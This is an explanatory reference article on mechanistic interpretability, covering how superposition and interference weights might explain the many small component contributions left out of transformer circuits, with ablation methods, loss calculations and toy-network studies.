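# Superposition interference as an explanation for many small circuit contributions

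## Small circuits, the missing few percent and the idea of interference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One of its main products is the circuit, a small set of parts that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits seldom account for all of a network's performance. A few parts often reproduce most of it, while the last few percent come from hundreds or thousands of other parts that each have a tiny effect.

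One proposed reason for the many small contributions is that a network stores more properties of its input than it has room to keep separate, so each one interferes slightly with the others. A compact explanation may leave these contributions out as noise if they come from interference, but if they are part of the real computation, leaving them out misses part of how the network works.

### The sum that every part adds to

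Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, the embedding, which a stack of layers then modifies. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and neurons, which respond to combinations of information at a single position.

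*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the running list of numbers as a "residual stream", which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Heads and neurons read from this sum and add their results back into it. A final matrix converts the sum into a score for each possible next token. The usual formula joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by a single matrix, but the paper showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the results.

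The additive structure lets researchers speak of one component's contribution, where a component is any part whose effect they can measure separately: a head, a neuron or a connection. It also lets them describe the connection between two distant components. Multiplying the matrix one component uses to write to the stream by the matrix the other uses to read from it gives a virtual weight, the effective strength of the link. Contributions add only inside the stream. Later layers respond to the sum in non-linear ways, so the effects of two components on the final prediction need not add up.

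Each layer also usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream.

Researchers score a model's predictions by their loss. For one token the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The loss on a task is the average over many tokens. If it rises by 0.01 nats, the typical probability of the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) has fallen by about 1%.

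### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. Features are hard to define precisely, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without settling firmly on one. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs). When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A later component reads a feature by measuring how far the activation points along that feature's direction.

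This is exact as long as the directions stand at right angles. Two dimensions have room for only two such directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Picture three arrows of length 1 on a clock face, pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. Any two of them are 120° apart, and their overlap (the dot product) is −1/2. If feature A is active at strength 1, the readout for A is 1, but the readouts for B and C, which should be 0, are −1/2. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the error. It cannot do so when more features are active:

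| Active at strength 1 | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row the three arrows cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder could then tell "all three" from "none". The arrangement works well if such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on 0.03%, so the readout is wrong on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs where any feature is active.

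Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. The linear readout for a feature is generally its own strength, scaled by how well the reading direction matches it, plus an interference term for every other active feature. Each interference term is the other feature's strength times its overlap with the reading direction. An overlap of 1/2 is large, and occurs only because there are just two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide network can have a great many interference terms that are each very small.

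Elhage and colleagues made the idea of superposition well known by showing it in small networks trained from scratch. They credited earlier speculation in interpretability and related ideas in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from few measurements. One of their networks had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

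They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and another of their results supports this caution. When there was room, the network represented features that tend to occur together at right angles to one another, which prevents the interference that would otherwise be most frequent. A calculation that treats features as independent may therefore overestimate the interference in a real network.

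### Testing a circuit by ablation

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines a circuit as the subset of a model's weights and non-linearities that maps earlier features to later ones, but notes that the term is fuzzy. A circuit hypothesis is the more precise claim that a named set of components and connections produces a given behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the two usual checks in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers can disable the named parts and see whether performance drops, or disable everything else and see whether it holds up. The second check exposes a missing few percent of performance. A standard case is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The researchers who studied this behaviour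 in the language model GPT-2 defined what their circuit does by disabling all the components outside it.

Researchers ablate, or disable, a component by replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement they choose. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing the head removes this constant too, and the damage can look like lost information. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies with the input. But the component may never produce that average, just as the average of points on a ring falls in the empty middle. Resampling ablation, which Chan and colleagues use, substitutes the component's output on another input. The component does produce this value, but it carries information about the wrong input.

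That wrong information can itself raise the loss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's output with the constant that minimizes the loss, and report smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. Swapping in the value from a closely matched input removes less information than this but produces a higher loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence that most of that loss comes from "spoofing", the false signal that the swapped value sends to the rest of the network. Some of what a circuit appears to miss may therefore come from the ablation method used to test it.

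Researchers often summarise the outcome as loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (baseline loss − circuit loss) ÷ (baseline loss − intact loss)

The intact loss is the model's loss without any ablations. The circuit loss is its loss after the ablations allowed under the hypothesis. The baseline is the loss of a thoroughly damaged model, such as one with every component ablated. The remainder is the part of the performance that is not reproduced under the hypothesis.

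An invented example shows how the numbers behave. Suppose that a model has 610 components and that researchers propose a circuit of ten.

| Components left intact | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 94% | 48% |
| 510 | 0.54 | 99% | 58% |
| 610 | 0.50 | 100% | 61% |

The ten components in the circuit recover 94% of the loss. The other 600 components, the tail, account for the remaining 0.24 nats. If they share it equally, each contributes 0.0004 nats, compared with an average of 0.376 for the ten in the circuit. Recovering 99% takes 510 components instead of ten. Even 94% may not be a good score, since the typical probability of the right token has dropped from 61% to 48%.

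The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the researchers had used a more badly damaged model as the baseline, with a loss of 8.50 nats, the same ten components would have recovered 97% with no change in what the components do.

Nor does the size of the remainder reveal what the tail is made of. Perhaps all 600 components help by 0.0004 nats. Or perhaps 300 of them lower the loss by 0.0020 nats each and the other 300 raise it by 0.0012 each. As long as the effects add, the total is the same 0.24 nats, but in the second case half the tail does harm. Ablating only the harmful half would bring the loss down to 0.14 nats, and loss recovered would come out at 109%. (It can be negative too, when a hypothesis leaves the model worse off than the baseline.)

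### The interference explanation and its rival

The interference explanation attributes the tail to superposition, and it rests on three premises:

1. The network's features overlap, because it stores more of them than it has dimensions.
2. The overlap puts small, unintended terms into the outputs of many components.
3. These terms add up to the remainder.

The first premise is plausible for language models because so many neurons share the residual stream, though the toy networks show only that superposition can happen. On the second premise, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features are forced into superposition too. In their account, this produces interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because of the compression and do nothing useful.

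The third premise has a problem. The remainder is performance that the model loses when researchers ablate the tail, but if the tail were only harmful noise, removing it should improve the model. Interference does seem to hurt performance. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a method that reduces interference by spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons, and reports better performance on the task. The explanation therefore needs a further assumption that doesn't follow from overlap alone. Training may have adjusted the rest of the network to the noise, for example by setting a threshold that cancels its usual level, so that the network performs worse without the noise. Or resampling may replace one set of interference terms with another that suits the input less well.

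The main rival explanation is that the tail consists of useful computation that nobody has described yet. Much of what a language model has to learn is narrow. In their work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama"; the direct path from the embedding to the output scores can raise the probability of that continuation. A component this specialised is inactive on most inputs. If it lowers the loss by 0.4 nats on one input in a thousand, it contributes 0.0004 nats on average, the same as in the invented example, but it would be a mistake to call it noise.

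Intended computation can also look scattered when researchers measure it in the wrong units, such as individual neurons. Shi and colleagues consider two features that each have their own neuron. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a trained four-neuron network that approximates the product of two numbers. Its neurons respond to mixtures of the two inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions and so needs no superposition. A network that spread one useful calculation over hundreds of neurons in this way would show a long tail of small, intended contributions.

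Both accounts can be true of the same network, and even of the same component, because an attention head that writes something useful into the residual stream may also write a little interference.

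## Theory: what interference predicts about small contributions

To tell noise from missed computation, we need to know roughly what the tail of small contributions would look like if it came only from interference. We can derive its size, its effect on the loss and its response to ablation from a fairly short calculation about overlapping directions.

### How large the overlaps are

Suppose that a layer has d dimensions and stores n features, with n larger than d. Feature j has strength fⱼ and a direction wⱼ of length 1, so the activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ. A component that reads feature i takes the dot product of this sum with wᵢ. Since the dot product of wᵢ with itself is 1, the result is

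readout of feature i = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over every j other than i

Inactive features have strength 0 and drop out, so the sum contains one interference term for each other active feature.

We can make a first estimate of each term's size by assuming the directions are random. If we choose d perpendicular axes, one of them along wᵢ, the squared components of wⱼ along these axes add up to 1 by Pythagoras. Because wⱼ is random, the average squared component is the same along every axis, so it is 1/d. The typical overlap between wᵢ and wⱼ is therefore about 1/√d, or about 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions, and it is negative as often as positive.

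If 20 other features are active at strength 1 and their terms have independent signs, the terms partly cancel. Their squares add to 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02, whose square root is 0.14, so an absent feature will typically read as about 0.14 or −0.14 instead of 0. If all 20 terms shared a sign, the error would be 0.63. To hold the typical error fixed, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to the number of features active at once. Shi and colleagues report that it has to grow almost with the square of that number to keep the error of a single linear readout below a limit for every possible combination of active features.

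Training may not leave the directions random, but it can't spread them much more evenly. The squared overlaps among n directions of length 1, counting each pair twice, must add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. Training can still influence which features overlap. For example, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned perpendicular directions for features that occur together.

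Optimizing the linear readout doesn't help much either. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no linear readout can recover more than a fraction d/n of their total variance, which is 10% here. A non-linear readout such as a ReLU can do far better when few features are active.

### From one readout to a thousand components

The same geometry applies to a component's effect on the model's predictions. A head or neuron writes a vector into the residual stream, and its direct contribution to a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's direction in the final matrix. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 0.3 that is unrelated to some token, whose direction has length 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the head still shifts that token's score by about 0.3/√1,000, or 0.01. Nearly every component therefore makes a small contribution to nearly every token's score,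 whether or not the two are related.

If 1,000 components each add such a term, with a random sign and a standard deviation of 0.01, their net effect is typically √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. The sum of their absolute values is about 8, because the average size of a normally distributed term is 0.8 times its standard deviation. If every component contributed exactly 0.01 with the same sign, the sum would be 10.

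The absolute sizes of the contributions in the tail add up to 8, but their net effect is only 4% of that. This percentage shrinks as the number of components grows, to just over 1% for 10,000 components.

These figures depend heavily on the terms being independent. Components in one layer read the same residual stream, so one active feature can affect many of them at once. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair would raise the typical net effect from 0.32 to 1.05. A small shared bias towards the right token would have a similar effect. If it averaged 0.001 per component, the total bias would be 1.0, or three times the net noise, even though a bias one tenth the size of the spread is hard to detect in any single component.

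### What the noise does to the loss

A model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If zᵢ is the score of token i and t is the token that actually comes next, the loss is −zₜ + ln Σ exp(zᵢ). Let the tail add an extra amount eᵢ to each score. With pᵢ for the probabilities before this addition, the loss changes by

−eₜ + ln Σ pᵢ exp(eᵢ)

When the additions are small, the logarithm is close to the average of e under the probabilities p, plus half its variance under p. The change in loss is then approximately

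(average of e under p − eₜ) + ½ × (variance of e under p)

The bracket compares what the tail adds to a typical candidate with what it adds to the right token. If e averages zero and is independent of which token comes next, the bracket averages zero too. Only the variance is left, and it can't be negative:

expected cost of noise ≈ ½ × expected variance of e under the model's output probabilities

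For two equally likely options, the variance of e under p is (e₁ − e₂)²/4. If each component adds independent terms with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both scores, the squared difference averages 0.0002 and the variance averages 0.00005. Each component then raises the loss by half that, or 0.000025 nats. A thousand components raise it by 0.025 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 2.5%. The increase depends on how uncertain the model is. If the model gave one option a probability of 99%, the same thousand components would raise the loss by only 0.001 nats.

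*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) uses the same expression as its measure of effectiveness. For any small change to the scores, half the variance under p approximates how far the model's output distribution moves, whether or not the change improves the predictions. The bracket determines whether the loss goes up or down.

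For small contributions, the bracket can easily outweigh the variance. Suppose a component shifts the logit gap between two equally likely tokens by 0.01. This lowers the loss by about 0.005 nats when it favours the right token and raises it by about as much when it favours the wrong one. The variance term adds only 0.0000125 nats, so the component has no net effect on average if it favours the right token 50.125% of the time. A very slight tendency to favour the right token is therefore enough to make up for the noise, and a tiny effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing useful.

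The harm from interference depends on the square of the noise, and squared overlaps average 1/d, so doubling a network's width d should roughly halve the harm. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found this pattern in toy networks that had to compress and reconstruct many features. When the networks stored all the features in overlapping directions, their loss was nearly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, loss fell with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91, compared with 1 for exact proportionality to 1/d. This is consistent with interference causing much of the loss, but Shi and colleagues note that a match between exponents doesn't identify the cause.

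### The wrong sign

Liu and colleagues treat interference as harmful because it raises the model's loss. In work on circuits, omitting a part of the network can be harmful because the explanation then recovers less of the loss. These two effects conflict for pure noise, since removing noise that raises the loss should lower it.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.50 nats, the baseline has a loss of 4.50, and the tail consists of the thousand noisy components above. Deleting the tail should lower the loss to 0.475, so loss recovered would be 100.6%. If the noise never reached the output, deleting the tail would not change the loss.

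Replacing the tail's contribution with its value on an unrelated input should also leave the average loss unchanged. The new values come from the same distribution as the old ones and are just as independent of the right token. This holds only if the whole tail comes from a single other input, because drawing each component's output from a different input breaks any correlations between them. If two components normally cancel, at 0.3 and −0.3, their separately resampled outputs no longer do, and the net noise grows.

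Pure noise therefore can't explain the 0.24 nats that the invented ten-component circuit left to a tail of 600 components. Noise could be that large, since a spread of 0.04 per component would give about 0.24 nats between two evenly matched options. But removing that noise would lower the loss by 0.24 nats, while removing the tail in the example raises it by that amount.

Training makes the problem harder still. Gradient descent can scale a head's output by changing its output matrix. At a minimum of the training loss, a slight change of scale brings no improvement. In the last layer of a model without normalisation, the scores are linear in this scale and the loss is convex in it, so the current scale minimises the loss and turning the head off cannot lower the average training loss. If a component wrote only noise, training would shrink its output to nothing.

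Interference survives training because the weights that write a useful feature also write its overlaps with other features. Turner and colleagues point out that a virtual weight is a product of the transformer's matrices, so ablating one does not correspond to any edit of the model's actual parameters. Training therefore cannot switch off harmful virtual weights one by one, and they should be common. A fully trained model should have few whole heads or neurons that do harm on average over the training data, because training can switch those off, although some may do harm on a particular task.

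### Why removing the tail might still raise the loss

Part of the tail may correct interference from elsewhere. Suppose a head does something useful but also raises an unrelated token's score by 0.3, while thirty small components each lower that score by 0.01. In the intact model, these effects cancel. If researchers put the head in the circuit and ablate the thirty small components, the unwanted 0.3 returns. This raises the loss by about 0.16 nats whenever the unrelated token is wrong but otherwise evenly matched with the right one. Removing both the unwanted increase and its corrections would leave the loss unchanged. The corrections are therefore useful in this model but would be unnecessary in a wider one.

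Trained networks contain such corrections. Shi and colleagues describe one in a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. A feature excites an output that it should not affect, while a second neuron inhibits that output and the final ReLU removes any remaining negative value. In the tiny language model of Turner and colleagues, one feature receives information about a token's position along two routes that almost cancel, which leaves a roughly constant value. Ablating one route would expose the variation in the other.

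Networks that compute in superposition over many layers have to suppress error. Each layer receives slightly wrong values and passes the errors on, and once these are large enough to activate neurons that should be inactive, those neurons add more error. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs networks by hand in which the error could grow exponentially with depth, and corrects this by inserting an extra layer after each layer of computation. Networks can also compute far fewer features in superposition than they can store. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves for certain families of logical tasks that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features, whereas the number of features that n dimensions can store grows exponentially with n.

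The ablation itself may cause the rise in loss. In the standard account of superposition, a negative bias before a ReLU stops interference from getting through. If the threshold is 0.4 and the interference has a spread of 0.14, it gets through about 0.2% of the time. An ablation that doubled the spread would raise this to 8%. The loss then rises even though the tail carried no useful information, because the rest of the network receives inputs it never normally receives, as it does when zero ablation removes a constant.

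Hänni and colleagues note that the outputs of GPT-2 small hardly change when researchers move its activations a short distance from their usual values, which they regard as weak evidence of error correction. Such a model could correct for the loss of one small component but might not for the loss of 600 at once. Ablating them together would then have a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and researchers would be wrong to divide the remainder equally among the components.

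The choice of metric matters too. Some tests compare a circuit's outputs with those of the intact model rather than with the text that came next, so any change counts against the circuit, even an improvement. The formula for half the variance shows how misleading this can be. If a useful tail shifts the scores as much as the 0.025-nat noisy tail above, and training has scaled it as well as possible, deleting it raises the loss by 0.025 nats. Resampling either tail amounts to deleting it and adding fresh noise, and that noise raises the loss by another 0.025 nats.

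| Tail | Ablation | Change in loss (nats) | Divergence from the intact model's outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Delete | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Noise | Resample whole | 0 | 0.050 |
| Useful | Delete | +0.025 | 0.025 |
| Useful | Resample whole | +0.050 | 0.050 |

The last column is the same for both tails. A test that requires matching outputs will show a remainder even when the tail is pure noise, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of tail.

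Finally, the tail may be real computation, as a construction by Hänni and colleagues illustrates. Their network computes, for every pair of inputs, whether both are active. Giving each pair its own neuron would take a huge number of neurons, so each neuron is instead connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. A later component computes whether inputs A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs sometimes set off the same neurons, but averaging keeps that interference small. If the average is over 100 neurons, each supplies only 1% of the answer, even though all of them are part of the intended mechanism.

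This existence proof may have little bearing on networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in the required width, the eighth power of a logarithm, is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model whose two attention heads solve a task perfectly. The heads attend to different tokens, and what each one copies depends on tokens that it isn't attending to. The model uses the interference pattern between the heads to solve the task, so removing that pattern as noise would also remove the answer.

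### Noise only relative to a task

The same input always produces the same interference, because the input determines which features are active and the weights determine how much they overlap. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. The noise is whatever the network computes that the larger one would not. It averages out only over inputs varied enough that the interference has no consistent relation to the right answer.

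Many circuit studies use much less varied inputs. If every prompt follows one template, such as two people going to a shop, many of the same features are active every time, so their interference is close to a fixed offset. With the thousand components above, this offset would typically change the gap between two candidate tokens by 0.45. When the candidates are otherwise evenly matched, that moves the loss by about 0.2 nats, up or down by chance. Deleting accidental interference could therefore raise the loss on one narrow task even though it would help on average. Researchers also tend to study behaviours that a model performs well, which may favour cases where the interference happened to help.

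Independence also fails when features occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the networks gave them overlapping directions. When "December" is present, the overlap raises the readout for "Christmas", which is usually correct. This effect is an interference term under the formula at the start of this section, but it carries information about the target. Prieto and colleagues found this constructive interference mainly in networks that had very few dimensions or were trained with a penalty on large weights. They accept that interference acts as noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

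An interference term can be useful, whereas an interference weight is by definition irrelevant or harmful. In practice, this distinction is slightly blurred. Olah and colleagues note that researchers' features are often not perfectly clean, so keeping some interference weights may lower the loss very slightly.

### Four predictions

If the many small contributions are mostly interference, they should largely cancel. For 1,000 independent terms, the net effect should be about 4% of the sum of their sizes. A much larger net effect suggests that the terms share a function or a source. Heavy cancellation is weaker evidence for interference, because components that have learned to correct one another also cancel.

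Accidental overlaps should also differ between training runs. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points have the same useful things to learn, but there is no reason for the same unrelated features to overlap in both. Olah and colleagues use this comparison on toy networks. It works best for connections between things that researchers can match across models, such as tokens. Two models may well put the same useful calculation in different heads, so a difference between heads is weak evidence of interference.

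On varied text, resampling the whole tail from one other input should leave the average loss unchanged. If the tail is useful and well scaled, resampling it should instead raise the loss about twice as much as deleting it would.

If the tail is interference, deleting it should do no harm. A fair test keeps the tail's average value in place, in case the rest of the network depends on it, and measures the loss on the text that actually came next. The test needs far fewer tokens when it is run on the whole tail. For two evenly matched options, one component with a spread of 0.01 shifts the loss on a single token by about 0.007 nats in either direction, but raises it by only 0.000025 nats on average. Distinguishing that average from zero by two standard errors takes about 320,000 independent tokens for one component, and about 320 for all thousand components together.

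## Toy networks in which the intended circuit is known

Toy networks make it possible to check whether a small contribution is part of the intended computation. Researchers choose a task, train a network that is too narrow for it, and compare the connections that appear with the ones the task needs. They cannot do this with a language model because nobody has a list of the connections it ought to contain.

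In July 2025, Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in toy networks whose intended circuit is known. They call their note "very preliminary" and want readers to give it no more weight than an informal talk to colleagues. Most of the results are plots of one or two small networks, so they are better evidence that an effect can occur than of how often it does.

### Copying 100 features through 20 dimensions

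Their starting point is the network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it with a matrix W, expands it again with the same matrix transposed, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Olah and colleagues read this network as a set of simple circuits, each copying one input to the matching output. With enough room, each circuit would be a single connection of strength 1 and all other connections would be 0, so the connection matrix would be the identity matrix.

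In the compressed network, the effective connections are the entries of U = WᵀW. The entry Uᵢⱼ is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, so any overlap is also a virtual weight from feature j to the output for feature i, whether or not the task requires that connection.

The first toy network has 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. U has 10,000 entries, of which the task needs 100. If all the directions have length 1, the lower limit on squared overlaps from the previous section means the other 9,900 entries have a typical size of at least 0.20. An average input has two active features, so an output usually receives one or two unwanted terms of about this size. A modest negative bias can remove most of them.

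In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained four networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. The first had twelve hidden neurons, which are enough to do this exactly because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The other three compressed the computation into ten, eight and six neurons. They then switched on one input at a time and estimated how much it excited and inhibited each output through the hidden neurons.

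With twelve neurons, an input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, it also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, although excitation exceeded inhibition only at its own output. The task did not change, so the extra contributions came from compression into fewer neurons.

The same paper warns against treating all such cancellation as interference. A network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" by exciting the output if either input is on and inhibiting it if both are. When both are on, the excitation and inhibition cancel to give the right answer, even in a network with plenty of capacity.

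### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference.

Researchers can compare each virtual weight with its ideal value, which is what the weight would be without compression. The observed weight is the ideal weight plus an interference term. In principle, researchers could find the ideal values by making every virtual weight a free parameter and continuing to train. The interference should then disappear, although the larger network might also learn connections that the small one did not encode even in compressed form.

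The other definition uses the loss:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss with Uᵢⱼ set to zero − loss of the intact network

A weight with a clearly positive ΔL is real, and one with a ΔL of zero or below is interference. ΔL is called helpfulness elsewhere in this reference.

The definitions can disagree about the same weight. Suppose a connection should have strength 1 but compression has shrunk it to 0.8. Compared with the ideal, it contains −0.2 of interference. Judged by its effect on the loss, it is a real weight, because removing it would raise the loss. Another connection might have an ideal strength of zero but cancel an error from elsewhere in the compressed network. Its whole value is interference by the first definition, but it is real by the second, because removing it raises the loss.

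This matters for circuits because what a compact explanation should include depends on its aim. The ideal weights are enough to show what the network would compute with more room, but reproducing the actual network's performance also requires the corrections.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A set of 10 million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, and Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features. Testing every pair by ablation is infeasible at that scale, but they think ablation tests should be feasible for a small sample of weights.

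### Agreement between training runs

Olah and colleagues trained the 100-feature network a second time with a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its sample of training data. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other.

In two toy networks whose intended circuit was known in advance, the real weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the networks. The interference weights settled into a more regular structure but still did not agree fully. This matches the theory's prediction for accidental overlaps.

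The idea for the comparison came from work on language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study, broke the activity of a one-layer model into features and measured how strongly each feature pushed the model towards each token. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, plotted these weights for two separately trained models and saw a similar pattern. The toy network shows that interference can produce such a plot, but not that it produced Batson's.

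Agreement between runs may also be misleading. When Olah and colleagues designed a more realistic toy task, they found that under some settings both runs could arrive at the same arrangement of overlapping features, so even accidental overlaps would match. Under other settings, the two runs made very different all-or-nothing choices about their weights. The researchers had to search for a task that avoided both outcomes, so the clean separation in their plots is partly a result of that search.

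### Why size alone fails

In the first toy network, a cutoff on size would separate real weights from interference fairly well, since real weights are close to 1 and interference weights are much smaller. A cutoff would work less well in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* described a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose plausible connections overlapped in size with its implausible ones.

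To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with one in which each output combines several inputs:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The network still passes its input through a narrow layer, but it now uses separate matrices to compress and expand it. It has 128 features and 16 dimensions. The target matrix A consists of eight blocks of 16 features each, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every entry of v is −0.1, and each input is active 30% of the time.

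The task needs about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections, and many of those are weak. An idealised calculation shows why a cutoff would not cleanly separate them from interference. If the network reproduced the real weights exactly and the interference weights were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cutoff of 0.25 would keep about 154 real weights and lose the other 51. Because there are so many interference weights, about 100 of them would also pass, making up two in five of the selected connections.

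A second training run would help a great deal. If interference were independent between runs, fewer than one interference weight on average would exceed 0.25 in both. However, the 51 weak but real connections would still be missing.

Even the largest weights can come from interference. Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These large weights do no harm, because the source feature is never active when the target matters, but a diagram of only the strongest connections would still include them.

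### Cheaper measures

If size is unreliable and ablating every weight is too expensive, researchers need a measure that they can compute for all the weights at once. Olah and colleagues tried four:

| Measure | Score for the weight from input j to output i |
|---|---|
| Size | Uᵢⱼ |
| Expected attribution | Uᵢⱼ × average of xⱼ, with xⱼ counted as 0 whenever output i is inactive |
| Target-weighted attribution | Uᵢⱼ × average of xⱼ, weighted by the strength of output i |
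| Frequency | Share of inputs on which xⱼ and output i are both active |

The two attribution measures give a large weight a low score if it is rarely used. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input and output are active together on one example in a thousand, with an average input strength of 0.5 on those examples, has an expected attribution of 0.00025. A weight of 0.1 used on one example in ten, at the same average strength, scores 0.005, which is 20 times as much.

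For the comparison, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001 (this change in loss is ΔL). They first looked at precision (the share of selected weights that are real) and recall (the share of real weights that are selected). They then argued that recall is the wrong target, since missing an important weight is much worse than missing a trivial one. When they replaced recall with the sum of ΔL over the selected weights, the measures that take little compute looked much more promising.

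One weakness of that sum is that it adds the effects of removing weights one at a time. Suppose two weights of 0.2 and −0.2 feed the same output from inputs that are always active together at strength 1. The weights cancel, so they cause no error. Removing either one alone leaves a squared error of 0.04, which makes both look useful, but removing both causes no error.

The toy task may also understate how well the measures that use co-activity work. Its inputs are all active equally often and independently of one another, so co-activity varies much less than it does in real text. Turner and colleagues, who later scored the connections of a language model, regard the two attribution measures as reasonable proxies for effectiveness. But effectiveness has no sign, so even a perfect measure of it would not distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones.

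Another possible shortcut is to treat the narrow network's weights as a compressed copy of a wider network's weights and recover the originals mathematically. The usual methods assume that the compressed weights are sums of the originals, but Olah and colleagues doubt that this holds. For example, a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension can store them in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 then doubles both, whereas the sum of the two original weights would be 4.

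### Deleting the low-ranked weights

The theory predicts that deleting interference will do no harm. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 128-feature toy network. They rebuilt the network with one change, keeping the matrix that compresses the input fixed at its initial values, because this reproduced the earlier patterns most reliably.

The method learns a ranking of all the virtual weights. At each training step, it picks at random how many weights to keep, suppresses the lower-ranked ones, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the network's loss. Because the number kept varies, the method has to find one order that works for both small and large selections, with each larger selection containing all the smaller ones. Unlike ΔL, the learned ranking accounts for the combined effect of removing many weights.

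To evaluate the ranking, Arora and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss on test data. At its best, the reduced network had a lower loss than the intact one, so the deleted weights together had been increasing the loss.

This is direct evidence that interference can behave as the theory predicts. Omitting a tail made up only of such weights would raise loss recovered above 100%.

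The reduced network is better because deleting virtual weights partly undoes the compression. Training did not overlook this solution. As in a transformer, training cannot adjust the virtual weights one by one, and deleting them individually generally produces a matrix that no setting of the 16-dimensional network could match.

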